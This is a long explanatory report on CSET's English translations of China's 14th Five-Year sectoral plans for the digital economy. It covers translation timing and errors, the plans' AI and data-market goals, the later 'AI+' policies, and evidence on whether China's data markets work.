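# CSET translations of China's 14th Five-Year sectoral plans for the digital economy

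## Which of the plans has CSET put into English?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, translates Chinese policy documents into English. These include some of the sectoral plans issued under China's 14th Five-Year Plan, but CSET's published lists do not include the two broadest plans for the digital economy. The 14th Five-Year Plan set the state's economic, technological and social goals for 2021 to 2025. After the National People's Congress, China's parliament, passed it in March 2021, ministries and other central bodies issued their own plans for single industries and policy fields. Several of these deal with data, computing power and digital technology.

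### From the Party's proposal to a ministry's action plan

Five-year plans were first used to run a planned economy, and the English word "plan" still suggests production quotas. In 2006 the Chinese government switched from the term *jihua* (计划) to *guihua* (规划), but both are translated as "plan" in English. The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing for "Changes Unseen in a Century"* (2026) interprets the switch as a move from prescription to guidance, in which the leadership uses the plan to signal its top priorities, and departments and provinces write their own plans to match. Even so, the industries and technologies in the current plan stand to receive preferential finance and policy support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

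The main document for 2021 to 2025 is titled an "outline", but it is the fullest public text of the plan. Beijing also used that label for the longest and most authoritative versions of earlier plans, according to the introduction to CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021). The Outline has 65 articles in nineteen parts and fills about 140 pages in English. Part Five, on digitalization, takes up roughly eight of those pages, and CSET remarks that the Outline has relatively few numerical targets. Readers who want to know what the government meant to do about data markets or computing centres need the sectoral plans one level down.

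Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, compares the planning cycle to a set of Russian dolls. The Party comes first: its Central Committee adopts a proposal in the autumn, and the National People's Congress approves an Outline on that basis the following March. Next come general plans from the bodies that coordinate a whole field. For digital policy there are two:

- The National Informatization Plan came out on 28 December 2021 from the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, the parent body of China's internet regulator. "Informatization" (信息化) is the Chinese policy term for spreading digital technology through the economy, government and society.
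- The Digital Economy Development Plan is the work of the State Council, China's cabinet, which finished it in December 2021 and released it in January 2022.

Creemers found very little in the informatization plan about laws, regulations or budgets. Those details fall to ministries and local governments.

Most of the plans CSET has translated come from ministries. *"14th Five-Year" Plan for the Development of the Big Data Industry* (2022) is a translation of a plan by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). *Special Plan for the Technology Factor of Production Market* (2022) is a translation of a Ministry of Science and Technology plan on the market in technology contracts and research results; a "factor of production" is an economic input, such as land, labour or capital. *Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of the National Standards System* covers technical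 standards. China's standards administration issued the original with nine other ministries, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. *Outline of the Medium- to Long-Term Development Plan*, translated from a text on the Ministry of Transport's website, covers transport science and technology up to 2035.

An action plan is narrower and can come late in the five-year cycle. CSET's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) translates a document that six bodies, led by MIIT and including the central bank, issued in October 2023. Its title does not mention a five-year plan, but its targets run to 2025, with separate figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in an appendix. It covers computing power in far more detail than a general plan could.

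Some sectoral plans cover the five-year period but are based on documents other than the Outline. MIIT names the Outline as the basis of its big data plan, and the standards plan is based on the Outline and a separate standardization strategy of October 2021. But the Ministry of Science and Technology bases its technology market plan on three sets of joint "Opinions" by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, and the transport plan is based on a transport strategy and a national science and technology plan to 2035.

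### How CSET makes a translation

The title pages of CSET's translations credit Etcetera Language Group, an outside company, as translator and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, as editor, though CSET describes the translations as the product of an in-house team. Both names appear on its May 2021 version of the Outline and on its 2026 translations.

Every translation opens with a short introduction in which CSET explains what the document is for and picks out what it finds notable. The title follows in both languages, with the issuing bodies and the web addresses of the Chinese text and an archived copy, so readers can check the English even if a ministry moves or deletes its page. Most title pages also give the day's exchange rate, which was 6.4 yuan to the dollar for the big data plan and 7.3 for the action plan on computing power, which CSET shortens to "compute".

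The translator puts the Chinese in brackets after terms that have a fixed political meaning or no settled English equivalent. For example, "independently controllable (自主可控)", which recurs in the digital plans, describes technology that China can make and run without depending on foreign suppliers. Few readers would guess this from the English alone. Murphy also keeps a public spreadsheet of such terms, the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, with support from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory.

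CSET also adds footnotes, each marked as a translator's note. One of the most useful concerns 强国 (*qiangguo*), literally "strong nation", which CSET renders as "powerhouse" in the big data plan, so that China is to become "a manufacturing powerhouse, a cyber powerhouse, and a Digital China". In the note, CSET states this choice and refers readers to a longer discussion of the word. Without the note, someone who sees "cyber superpower" in another translation could easily mistake it for a different and more aggressive goal. By 2026 CSET had refined its rule, using "world power" where the translator takes the word in its general geopolitical sense and keeping "powerhouse" for particular fields. It also explains that a *qiangguo* ranks above a "great power" (大国).

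Other notes explain English phrases that are easy to misread. CSET's *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2026) includes a growth target for "large-scale" (规模以上) manufacturing. A note explains that the term covers any company with annual operating income of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million at the exchange rate on the title page, so it includes firms that are small by most standards. The compute action plan calls for "winner-takes-all open competition" (揭榜挂帅), which is a prize scheme, according to CSET's note, though it sounds like a remark about market structure. The government publishes a list of the breakthroughs it wants, and any person or group that delivers one can win a cash award.

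CSET also uses the notes to acknowledge guesswork. Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), and in its 2026 translations CSET tells readers that the choice between the two is at the translator's discretion. That warning would have been useful in the earlier digital plans, where a stock slogan about balancing development with 安全 is translated as "coordinate development and safety" in the big data plan and "coordinate development and security" in the compute action plan. The compute plan's translator also left out CEPS, an English acronym attached to a term for carbon efficiency, and explained in a note that they could not work out what it stood for.

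### The translations and their dates

These are the CSET translations that relate to the digital economy in the 14th plan period. The dates for the first five come from an August 2025 "Translation Snapshot" (CSET, 2025), which gathers CSET's main translations on one theme. The dates for the compute plan come from its title page.

| Document | Issuer | Chinese date | CSET translation | Days between |
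|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Outline | National People's Congress | 12 March 2021 | 12 May 2021 | 61 |
| Big data industry plan | MIIT | 30 November 2021 | 4 February 2022 | 66 |
| National standards system plan | Standards administration and nine other ministries | 15 December 2021 | 19 January 2022 | 35 |
| Transport science and technology plan | Ministry of Transport (publisher) | 24 January 2022 | 15 May 2023 | 476 |
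| Technology factor of production market plan | Ministry of Science and Technology | 30 September 2022 | 21 November 2022 | 52 |
| Compute infrastructure action plan | MIIT and five other bodies | 8 October 2023 | 27 November 2023 | 50 |

Five of the six took between five and ten weeks. The transport plan took more than fifteen months.

The Chinese dates are less definite than a table suggests, because a ministry may finish a plan well before releasing it. According to the title page, MIIT finalized the big data plan on 15 November 2021 and released it on 30 November. An earlier Snapshot by CSET (2022) uses the first date, and the 2025 Snapshot uses the second. The Ministry of Science and Technology didn't upload its technology market plan until 25 October 2022. CSET's translation followed 27 days later, the shortest delay of the six by that measure. SESEC dates the standards plan 6 December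 2021, nine days before CSET's date. The web address of the transport plan contains the date 25 March 2022, two months after the date in the Snapshot. Counted from then, the delay is 416 days, still by far the longest.

### The two plans that are missing

The October 2022 Snapshot covers six Chinese technology strategies, old and new. The August 2025 Snapshot covers the Outline and six follow-up plans, including plans for education and agriculture. Neither list includes the Digital Economy Development Plan or the National Informatization Plan, and web searches turn up no CSET translation of either plan.

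This does not prove that none exists, because CSET presents the Snapshots as selections of its "most noteworthy" translations from a larger catalogue. The 2025 list omits the compute action plan and CSET's *Shanghai Municipal 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), a long excerpt from that city's plan for science and technology. CSET may therefore have translated one of the two digital plans without listing it, though this is unlikely for documents of their rank.

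Neither Snapshot explains the omission. In 2022 CSET commented on two other gaps in the series, saying it had "not yet observed" successors to the previous period's plans for strategic emerging industries and for science and technology innovation. That cannot apply to the digital plans, which had been public for about nine months by then.

The gap matters little for the informatization plan, because DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published a full English version, *14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatization*. Creemers was the lead translator, working with Hunter Dorwart, Kevin Neville and Kendra Schaefer. Johanna Costigan and Graham Webster edited the translation, which runs to about 21,000 words. DigiChina uses "cyber superpower" and "data factors" where CSET uses "cyber powerhouse" and "data factors of production", so readers comparing the texts have to match the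 terms.

The Digital Economy Development Plan is worse served. No complete English translation by anyone has surfaced, only summaries:

- Xinhua's *China plans to boost digital economy in 2021-2025* (2022), the state news agency's report on the release.
- China Justice Observer's *China Unveils Five-Year Plan (2021-25) for Digital Economy Development* (2022), a short digest on a legal news site.
- UNEP's *14th Five Year Plan for the Development of Digital Economy*, an abstract in a database of the United Nations Environment Programme.
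- A summary by SESEC for readers interested in standards.

All four give the headline target, but the exact wording of what the State Council wants done, and by whom, is available only in Chinese.

### Into the next planning cycle

CSET kept translating documents on the same subjects as the 14th plan period was ending. CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), published in April, translates a text by China's main planning agency, its data administration and MIIT. CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), published a month later, translates an MIIT notice about a campaign to improve computing infrastructure.

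For the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, CSET started with the top-level document, the proposal of the Party's Central Committee. The Committee adopted it on 23 October 2025, and Xinhua released the Chinese text and an official English translation five days later. CSET published its own translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), on 13 February 2026. In a note to it, Murphy writes that Xinhua's English "glosses over much of the nuance" of the Chinese. CSET's version is much more heavily annotated than its translations of the sectoral plans, with fourteen notes in the first eight pages. Its introduction, which CSET repeats on its web page, could mislead anyone citing it because it attributes the proposal to the Fifth Plenum of the 20th Central Committee. It was the Fourth, according to both the document itself and the text of the adoption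 notice beneath the title.

CSET's translation of the electronics plan with the note on "large-scale" firms followed on 22 July 2026, 321 days after MIIT and the market regulator released the original on 4 September 2025. The plan is a two-year programme for 2025 and 2026 rather than a five-year plan, and it spans the 14th and 15th planning periods. According to CSET, it aims to defend China's export markets and make domestic supply chains immune to foreign export controls, partly by replacing imported semiconductors more vigorously.

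The National People's Congress approved the 15th plan itself on 12 March 2026, but no CSET translation of it has turned up. Readers who don't know Chinese can use EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, or Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual version from a newsletter on Chinese politics. The Sinocism translation needs checking against the Chinese text beside it, because its credit line lists Claude Cowork, an AI tool, for translation and formatting and names no human translator.

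## What do the digital economy and informatization plans aim for, and what do they ask of AI?

Both plans aim to raise the 2020 share of China's GDP from the digital economy's core industries, 7.8%, to 10% in 2025, a target they took from the Outline. They also set goals for networks, software, online government and much else, but neither has a numerical target for artificial intelligence (AI). They mostly list AI research fields and uses that the state should promote. Beijing has set numerical AI targets in policies issued since August 2025, several of which CSET has translated.

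### The starting point in the Outline

Only one of the Outline's twenty main indicators is about the digital economy. It measures the core industries' share of GDP. These industries are an official statistical category for businesses that make digital goods and services, such as electronics, telecommunications and software. The target for their share is one of twelve that CSET's translation labels "anticipated". The other eight, which include cuts in carbon emissions and a minimum capacity for grain production, are "binding". So the government expected the digital share to reach 10% but did not oblige itself to meet that target.

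Part Five covers the digital economy, digital society and digital government, and the rules and security arrangements for them. It lists seven key industries: cloud computing, big data, the internet of things, the industrial internet (networks that connect factory machines), blockchain, AI, and virtual and augmented reality.

AI also comes first on the Outline's list of seven frontier research fields, ahead of quantum information and integrated circuits. The two-sentence entry calls for work on basic theory, dedicated chips, and open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software programmers use to build and train neural networks. It also names broad areas for innovation, including decision-making, images, speech and natural language. The Outline has one sentence on AI as an industry, covering datasets, open platforms and products such as smart medical equipment and delivery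 vehicles. It has even less on risk, calling for faster innovation in "AI security technology" and for better laws and ethical review rules in fields such as autonomous driving and online healthcare. None of these passages includes a number or a date.

### The Digital Economy Development Plan

The State Council's plan, *“十四五”数字经济发展规划* in Chinese, opens by defining the digital economy as the main form of economy after the agricultural and industrial ones. In this definition, data is its key factor of production and modern information networks are its main carrier. Its driving forces are the use of information and communication technology and the digital transformation of all factors of production. The definition ends with a political claim, that this new form brings fairness and efficiency closer together.

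The State Council's definition of the digital economy is much wider than the core industries covered by the 10% target. It includes a steelworks that runs its furnaces with sensors and software, but the steel doesn't count towards the core industries. Chinese planners call the growth of digital businesses "digital industrialization" (数字产业化) and the spread of digital methods through other businesses "industrial digitalization" (产业数字化). The plan promotes both, but the 10% target measures only digital industrialization.

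The State Council acknowledges several of China's weaknesses: poor innovation in key fields, supply chains that still depend on others, a digital divide that may be widening, and huge stores of data whose value remains largely untapped. Its plan responds with eight tasks and eleven special projects. The tasks cover infrastructure, data, the digital transformation of industry, the growth of digital industries, public services, governance, security, and international cooperation.

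Some of the content has little to do with technology. The State Council wanted stronger antitrust enforcement, and the security chapter includes work-injury insurance and housing-fund pilots for people in flexible employment. The National Development and Reform Commission (the main planning agency), the internet regulator and MIIT must supervise the work and report major matters to the State Council. The main text calls for more investment but gives no amounts.

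China Daily's *Highlights of the blueprint for China's digital economy in 2021-2025* (2022) gives seven of the plan's indicators in English. It has no 2020 figures for online retail and e-commerce, but the Chinese text of the informatization plan, *“十四五”国家信息化规划* (2021), gives both.

| Indicator | 2020 | 2025 target | Also a target in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core industries' share of GDP | 7.8% | 10% | The Outline; the informatization plan |
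| Users of IPv6, the newer internet address system | 460 million | 800 million | The informatization plan |
| Gigabit broadband users | 6.4 million | 60 million | The informatization plan |
| Online retail sales | 11.76 trillion yuan | 17 trillion yuan | The informatization plan |
| E-commerce transactions | 37.21 trillion yuan | 46 trillion yuan | Neither |
| Software and IT services | 8.16 trillion yuan | 14 trillion yuan | Neither |
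| Use of industrial internet platforms | 14.7% | 45% | Neither |

Some of these targets were less ambitious than they look, because the baselines are for 2020 and the State Council released the plan in January 2022. At the end of 2021, China had 608 million active IPv6 users and 34.56 million gigabit broadband users, according to *数字中国发展报告（2021年）* (2022), the official "Digital China" progress report for that year. China had therefore achieved more than half of the planned five-year increase in gigabit users, and more than two-fifths of the increase in IPv6 users, in the first year.

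The GDP share also came close to its target early. China's fifth national economic census put the core industries at 9.9% of GDP in 2023. But the census raised the estimate of that year's GDP by 2.7%, so the 9.9% and the 7.8% baseline use different GDP estimates, and the rise between them is approximate. Searches turned up no official figure for 2025 and no announcement that statisticians had redefined the core industries.

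### The National Informatization Plan

The informatization plan covers much more of the state and of daily life. Its ten tasks, in DigiChina's translation, are digital infrastructure, data, innovation, digital industries, the transformation of older industries, social governance, government services, welfare, international cooperation, and regulation. About half of this overlaps with the State Council's plan, and the rest extends to policing, courts, Party offices, schools, hospitals and online speech. The plan then lists ten "priority actions", each with separate goals for 2023 and 2025.

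The plan's indicators reflect this wider remit. The Chinese text has seventeen, plus an overall "Digital China development index", which should rise from 85 to 95, and all of them are "anticipated". Some are about industry. Electronics manufacturers should raise their research spending from 2.35% to 3.2%, and the share of companies that have digitized all their key business processes should rise from 48.3% to 60%. Others cover the courts and public services rather than the economy. The share of litigation conducted electronically should rise from 18% to 30%, take-up of the electronic social security card from 25% to 67%, and registered users of online government services from 400 million to 800 million.

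In DigiChina's online forum *Analyzing China’s 2021–2025 Informatization Plan*, Creemers called the plan the strategic blueprint for the Party's decisions over the next five years. He expected adjustments as events required, but no large change of direction. In his reading, Beijing was moving away from growth regardless of the consequences and wanted digital companies to serve social goals such as "common prosperity". He considered this "industrial policy for the digital age" and the first of its kind in the world.

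Paul Triolo, then a senior adviser at the Paulson Institute, was more doubtful. He pointed out that the plan's sentences usually have no grammatical subject, so readers can't tell who is supposed to "integrate" or "optimize" an industry. He also thought the drafters assumed that greater efficiency is always possible if everyone follows the plan. But private technology companies would have to do much of the work, and the government had spent the previous year campaigning to rein them in. Triolo took the call to "clarify the relationship between government and markets" as both a plea and a threat. He wondered whether young entrepreneurs would keep innovating in the meantime, and thought this might not be clear until the end of the plan period.

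The plan's last chapter supports Creemers as far as officials are concerned. The internet regulator and the planning agency must divide up the work, track progress and press ministries and regions to carry it out. Each ministry and region must also write its own plan. Triolo's objection is stronger for companies, because the plan encourages and guides them but doesn't assign work to any particular company.

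### Research, chips and uses of AI

On AI research, the Digital Economy Development Plan adds little to the Outline. It lists AI as one of nine strategic fields, alongside sensors, quantum information and new materials, and as one of five industries whose supply chains need strengthening. The informatization plan is more specific and calls for joint research with neuroscience, cognitive science and psychology, and for public datasets and an open-source AI community.

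The plan also covers hardware in more detail. It calls for better special-purpose chips for data centres, end devices and the "edge" computers between them, and for Chinese chips tuned to work with algorithm frameworks and operating systems. A fast chip is of little use to AI developers if their usual software runs badly on it, so the plan adds basic algorithm modules, software toolkits, a community of chip developers and shared tests of chip performance.

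For industry, the State Council's digital economy plan mentions machine vision and machine learning on farms, driverless delivery, smart manufacturing, and AI combined with virtual reality for shopping and entertainment. The informatization plan suggests exploring AI in heavy equipment for power, rail, aerospace and medicine, among other fields.

The two plans differ most on AI in government. In the State Council's plan, AI is one of several tools for monitoring economic statistics and analysing decisions. The informatization plan goes much further into social control. It calls for deeper use of image recognition and AI in public-order policing, stronger border controls, and "smart" systems to predict crime and warn of it early. It also promotes AI in neighbourhood governance and in building up grassroots political authority.

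The same plan proposes a series of "social experiments" to study AI's effects on the people and institutions that use it. DigiChina's translation lists experiments in medicine, city management, elder care, environmental governance, education and risk prevention. Researchers would examine, for example, whether AI applications are related to old people's happiness, and how AI affects teaching and students. A research platform would use large amounts of data to simulate whole social systems. The plan doesn't specify how many experiments to run or what should happen if the results are bad.

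### Standards, safety and ethics

The informatization plan makes AI a priority for patents and technical standards. It also calls for more research on AI legislation and for clarity about who is legally responsible in key applications. The main text of the State Council's plan has no passage on AI ethics, only general lines about security research on new technologies and self-discipline by companies.

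The English version of the informatization plan is misleading on ethics. The Chinese text calls for algorithm regulation, security reviews and ethical evaluation (伦理论证) of digital technologies, and it gives a coordinating role to the national science and technology ethics commission. DigiChina translates 伦理论证 as "theoretical elucidation" and the commission as the "State Science and Technology Theory Commission". The translators seem to have confused 伦理, "ethics", with 理论, "theory". The English also omits that the medical experiment was meant to include studying how AI affects privacy and ethics in disease control.

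The translation does preserve other references to ethics, including calls for research on ethical standards for AI and for principles that keep new technologies developing in ways that benefit society. Even so, someone who read only the English text would underestimate how much oversight the Chinese original calls for.

The closest either plan comes to an AI target is the priority action on frontier technologies. By 2023, research on AI, blockchain and quantum information should have made "notable advances", with a batch of demonstration projects in some industries. By 2025, there should be exemplary applications across whole industries, and businesses based on these technologies should be growing rapidly. These goals have deadlines but no numbers, so officials could claim to have met them with almost any result.

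### The "AI+" policies of 2025 and after

In August 2025, four months before the plan period ended, the State Council issued a set of "opinions", a type of policy directive, devoted entirely to AI. CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) describes it as a policy to speed up the adoption of AI in almost every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. The policy also aims to increase the data, computing power and talent available for AI, and to foster a thriving open-source ecosystem.

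The main numerical target is for uptake of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027, according to a notice on the Chinese government website, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the 'Artificial Intelligence+' Action* (2025). An AI agent is a program that can carry out a multi-step task with little supervision. The target is hard to check because the notice doesn't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, companies or devices. Digital Policy Alert's *State Council released opinions on deepening implementation of Artificial Intelligence Plus Action* (2025) lists further adoption objectives for 2030 and 2035.

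The opinions also call for progress on AI legislation, better security assessment and filing systems, and tiered governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025). These instructions to regulators have no numerical targets, unlike the opinions' goals for adoption.

Ministries then wrote versions for their own fields, much as they had done under the Outline. CSET has translated several, including *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) and the *“AI + Education” Action Plan*. The manufacturing version, CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), has the most numbers. MIIT and seven other bodies finalized it on 25 December 2025, in the last week of the 14th plan period. Its goals for 2027 include:

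- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 "high-level" AI agents for industry
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in widespread use
- two or three globally influential companies that dominate their ecosystems
- 1,000 companies chosen as benchmarks for others.

CSET notes that the appendices are unusually detailed for a national AI policy, and that the document stresses agents as well as generative AI. The document also names ways to lower companies' costs of developing and using AI, such as "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" that local governments can give them.

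Officials can count agents and datasets, so these targets are easier to check than "notable advances". But most of the targets measure how many things are produced or selected, not whether manufacturing gets better or cheaper. Ministries could reach 1,000 agents with little effect on factories, especially if they define "high-level" loosely.

One likely reason the 2021 plans had no such numbers is that AI already had a national plan, so there was less need to set separate AI goals in broader digital plans. The State Council had released the AI plan in July 2017, and DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) is an English version.

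The technology also changed. The Outline mentions speech and image recognition, delivery vehicles and smart medical equipment, and neither digital plan mentions large language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than a year after both plans were finished. By 2025, large language models could write software, answer customers' questions and help with design in almost any company, so it made more sense for the government to set targets for how widely people used AI.

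## How does the big data plan mean to turn data into a market?

MIIT's big data plan of November 2021 aims to let companies value, price and trade data under state supervision. It did not specify who holds which rights in data, and the Party and the State Council addressed that question only in outline a year later. Officials have since reported fast growth in data trading, but not how much of it goes through the exchanges the plan called for.

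The plan treats data as a factor of production, like land or labour. In 2019, China became the first country to formally recognize data as such, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, who later helped translate the informatization plan, told TechNode (2021) that data policy in the next five years would focus on letting people share, transfer, buy and sell data.

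Data is awkward to sell. The owner can copy it at almost no cost and sell it many times, but so can the first buyer. Buyers can't easily judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may not need to pay. The people the data describes may also object to the sale.

### What MIIT thought was wrong

CSET's translation gives MIIT's view of four weaknesses in the industry:

- Companies managed their data poorly, and few people were used to basing decisions on data.
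- China trailed the world's leaders in basic software, hardware and open-source frameworks.
- Property rights and trading rules were incomplete, and much data sat in separate systems that didn't connect.
- Sensitive data leaked or left the country illegally, and the data security industry was too weak to prevent it.

A commentary on the plan in China Electronics News (2022) describes the software gap more precisely. Chinese products depended on foreign code from the main big data systems (Hadoop, Spark and Flink). Because these systems are open source, foreign suppliers could not cut China off from them, but Chinese developers had little control over their future development. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, agreed with MIIT on trading rules. Its white paper on big data, *大数据白皮书* (2021), described the rules for data circulation as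 still at an early, exploratory stage.

### One number for the whole industry

The plan's main target is for the big data industry to grow from just over 1 trillion yuan in 2020 to more than 3 trillion yuan (about $470 billion at the exchange rate on CSET's title page) in 2025. MIIT expected growth to slow to about 25% a year, from more than 30% a year between 2016 and 2020.

Both figures are estimates. The plan calls for a unified method of measuring the industry, which suggests that officials had no agreed method when they set the target. The target is also a poor measure of whether a data market exists, because MIIT counts hardware and general-purpose software among the industry's products. A company that buys a database system adds to the total even if it never sells any data.

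### From ownership to trading

The market itself has no numerical target. MIIT describes the parts it needs, which fit together roughly like this:

1. **Property rights.** The government sets basic rules on who has which rights in data, depending on the kind of data. MIIT doesn't list the rights or the kinds.
2. **Valuation.** Officials write guidelines for working out what data is worth, with accounting principles, methods and procedures. Pilots start in the internet, finance, communications and energy industries, which already manage data fairly well.
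3. **Pricing.** The market sets the price, and the government supervises.
4. **Registration and settlement.** Market operators record data assets and settle the trades.
5. **Matching.** Trading platforms bring buyers and sellers together. State-owned and private companies can both help to build them, and China should have several fairly mature platforms by 2025.
6. **Disputes.** Arbitration deals with disagreements between the parties.

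To increase the supply of data, MIIT wanted a national survey and map of data resources, as well as databases for industries such as raw materials and electronics. It also encouraged companies to open up their search, e-commerce and social media data. MIIT didn't explain why a company would share profitable data with competitors.

MIIT wanted one large exception to the market, an "emergency allocation mechanism" that would let the authorities direct data where they need it in an epidemic or other emergency. The plan doesn't specify who could use this power, when it would lapse or whether the data's owners would be paid.

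### Grading, management and border controls

Companies and local governments are to sort data by type and grade it, so that they can protect the more important data more strictly. MIIT wanted a catalogue of "important data", whose holders would have to file records with the authorities and undergo regular assessments.

For everyday management, the plan relies on the Data Management Capability Maturity Assessment Model (DCMM), a national standard for rating how well an organization handles its data. MIIT encouraged local governments to help with training and to pay companies to adopt the standard. The standard addresses the first weakness in MIIT's list, and it matters for trade because buyers need to know that data is accurate and up to date.

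The security measures are part of a campaign called "Forged Shield". Selected regions were to test a system for sending data abroad, with a review of filings, risk assessments and security audits. A national monitoring platform, connected to big data platforms and internet data centres, would detect sensitive data and unusual flows and trace security incidents to their source. Stronger protection could make companies more willing to share data, but each review makes a sale slower and more expensive.

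### Where AI comes in

In 2021 MIIT saw AI mainly as one of several technologies to combine with big data, along with blockchain and edge computing. It wanted companies to offer data labelling (adding descriptions that a model can learn from) and more public datasets to be available for training, and both measures matter more now than they did then.

The plan also covers software to help doctors read medical images, and AI to assess credit risks and monitor cities for dangers. MIIT also wanted a "smart" platform for the police that would link data across industries and regions to predict security risks and target crime. The only safeguard in that passage is a call for the compliant use of data such as identity checks.

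### The same market in three other plans

The State Council's digital economy plan and the informatization plan came out within two months of MIIT's plan and describe almost the same market. All three list asset valuation, registration and settlement, matching, and dispute resolution, in that order. None defines the property rights that these steps depend on.

The State Council's plan puts more emphasis on public data. It suggests the government could open this data to everyone or authorize particular organizations to develop it. It also calls for a crackdown on the black market in data, tighter rules on collecting biometric information, and income sharing based on what each party contributes. In DigiChina's translation, the informatization plan adds transaction tracing, trial security assessments for data exports, protection for minors' personal information, and tax rules suited to data.

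The Ministry of Science and Technology applied the same idea to inventions and research results. Its technology market plan, in CSET's translation, aims for clear property rights, market prices and a national network of exchanges centred on the China Technology Exchange in Beijing, the Shanghai Technology Exchange and the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. Pilot schemes would give researchers ownership or long-term use of what they invent at work, giving them a reason to bring it to market.

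Technology was much easier to trade than data because China already had patents, a law on technology contracts and a national system for registering them. This let officials count 549,400 contracts worth 2.83 trillion yuan in 2020 and set a target of 5 trillion for 2025. That requires growth of about 12% a year, roughly half the rate of the previous five years. Companies sold more than 90% of the technology by value and universities only about 6%, which helps explain the attention to researchers' rights. MIIT had no comparable records from which to set a target for data trading.

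### Splitting up the rights

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council addressed data rights in December 2022, in their joint *Opinions* on "Constructing a Basic System for Data" (2022), which CSET has also translated. The Opinions separate the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, rather than deciding who owns it outright. For example, a hospital could hold patient records while a software company with permission to process them sells a tool for predicting disease.

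The Opinions also divide data by origin. Public data can be free when used for public welfare, but businesses may have to pay a government-guided price. The market sets prices for company data and personal information. Companies can't rely on blanket or forced consent to collect personal information. The leadership was wary of trade in raw data and preferred that public bodies offer products such as models or verification services.

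Data can be traded on or off exchanges. The government is to strictly limit the number of exchanges and keep them separate from companies that deal in data. Much of this is still tentative. The Opinions repeatedly use the word "explore" and call for more research on laws to protect data property rights.

China created the National Data Administration in 2023 to run this policy. The agency and sixteen other bodies issued the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), which covers 2024 to 2026. The plan describes data as still poor in quality and hindered in its circulation, problems MIIT had complained about two years earlier. Its goals include doubling the volume of data trades and growing the data industry by an average of more than 20% a year. It also addresses AI much more directly than MIIT did, and calls for scientific datasets to train large models.

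### Do the data markets work?

The growth in trade is the best evidence that they do. Companies' sales of data products and services rose by 39.8% in 2025, and the number of products rose by 29.29%, according to 央视新闻's *2025年我国企业数据产品和服务交易额同比增长39.8%* (2026), a state television report on a National Data Administration press conference. Doubling in three years takes growth of about 26% a year, so sales grew well above the necessary pace in 2025. Public bodies had also registered more than 130,000 public data resources by the end of 2025, as Gao Kang (高亢, 2025) reported for Xinhua in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB*.

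The supply of data for AI has grown too. Gao counted more than 100,000 "high-quality" datasets at the end of 2025, totalling over 890 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Seven cities were running labelling pilots that had supported the development of 260 models. By August 2026 the datasets had reached 1,815 petabytes, according to Xinhua. But the government had assigned some of this work to selected organizations, and the number of datasets doesn't show how many were sold.

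The trade figures have a similar weakness. The television report gives growth rates but no total in yuan, and it doesn't separate sales on exchanges from private deals. Trade could grow by 40% and still be tiny, or almost all of the growth could come from private deals.

The size of the industry doesn't settle the matter either. The "data industry" reached 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, more than double MIIT's target for the "big data industry", but the two categories are probably different. If they were the same, the industry would have grown by an average of about 47% a year since 2020, whereas it grew by 15.7% in 2025. The 2025 total includes AI software and "token services", which sell AI processing by the amount of text or other data handled. The figure comes from the National Data Administration's own research institute, according to China Daily's *Data Emerging as Accelerator of AI, Innovation,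 Report Says* (2026). Even on this broad measure, growth in 2025 was below the agency's goal of more than 20% a year.

Most of the data China produces never reaches a market. The country produced 52.26 zettabytes in 2025 (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), nearly 30 times the storage capacity of all its computing centres, according to CGTN's *China's data output reaches 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (2026). Much of that data may not be worth keeping, so the gap is weak evidence that the market has failed.

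The slow pace of building the market is a better reason for doubt. SESEC's *China Sets 2026 Key Work Agenda at National Data Working Meeting* reports the official view that data work shifted from designing institutions to putting the market into practice in 2025, the last year of MIIT's plan. The government also wants a single catalogue of public, company and personal data by 2029, but CSET notes that construction won't start until 2027. China has probably increased data trade and built datasets for AI, but the open, well-organized exchanges described in the 2021 plan remain unproven.

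### Errors in the English

Comparing CSET's translation with MIIT's Chinese text turns up several mistakes, and some affect the plan's main ideas.

| Chinese | CSET's English | More likely meaning | Does CSET print the Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 数据核灾 | "data nuclear disasters" | Using data to verify disaster damage | Yes |
| 密码 | "passwords" | Cryptography | No |
| 要素价格市场决定 | "the factor of production price market will be determined" | The market determines the price of data and other factors | No |
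| 数据要素化 | "the transformation of data factors of production" | Turning data into a factor of production | No |
| 全域数据 | "global data" | Data from every part of a system | No |
| 市场监管 | "supervision by the market" | Regulation of the market | No |
| 信用大数据 | "Big data in information" | Big data in credit | No |

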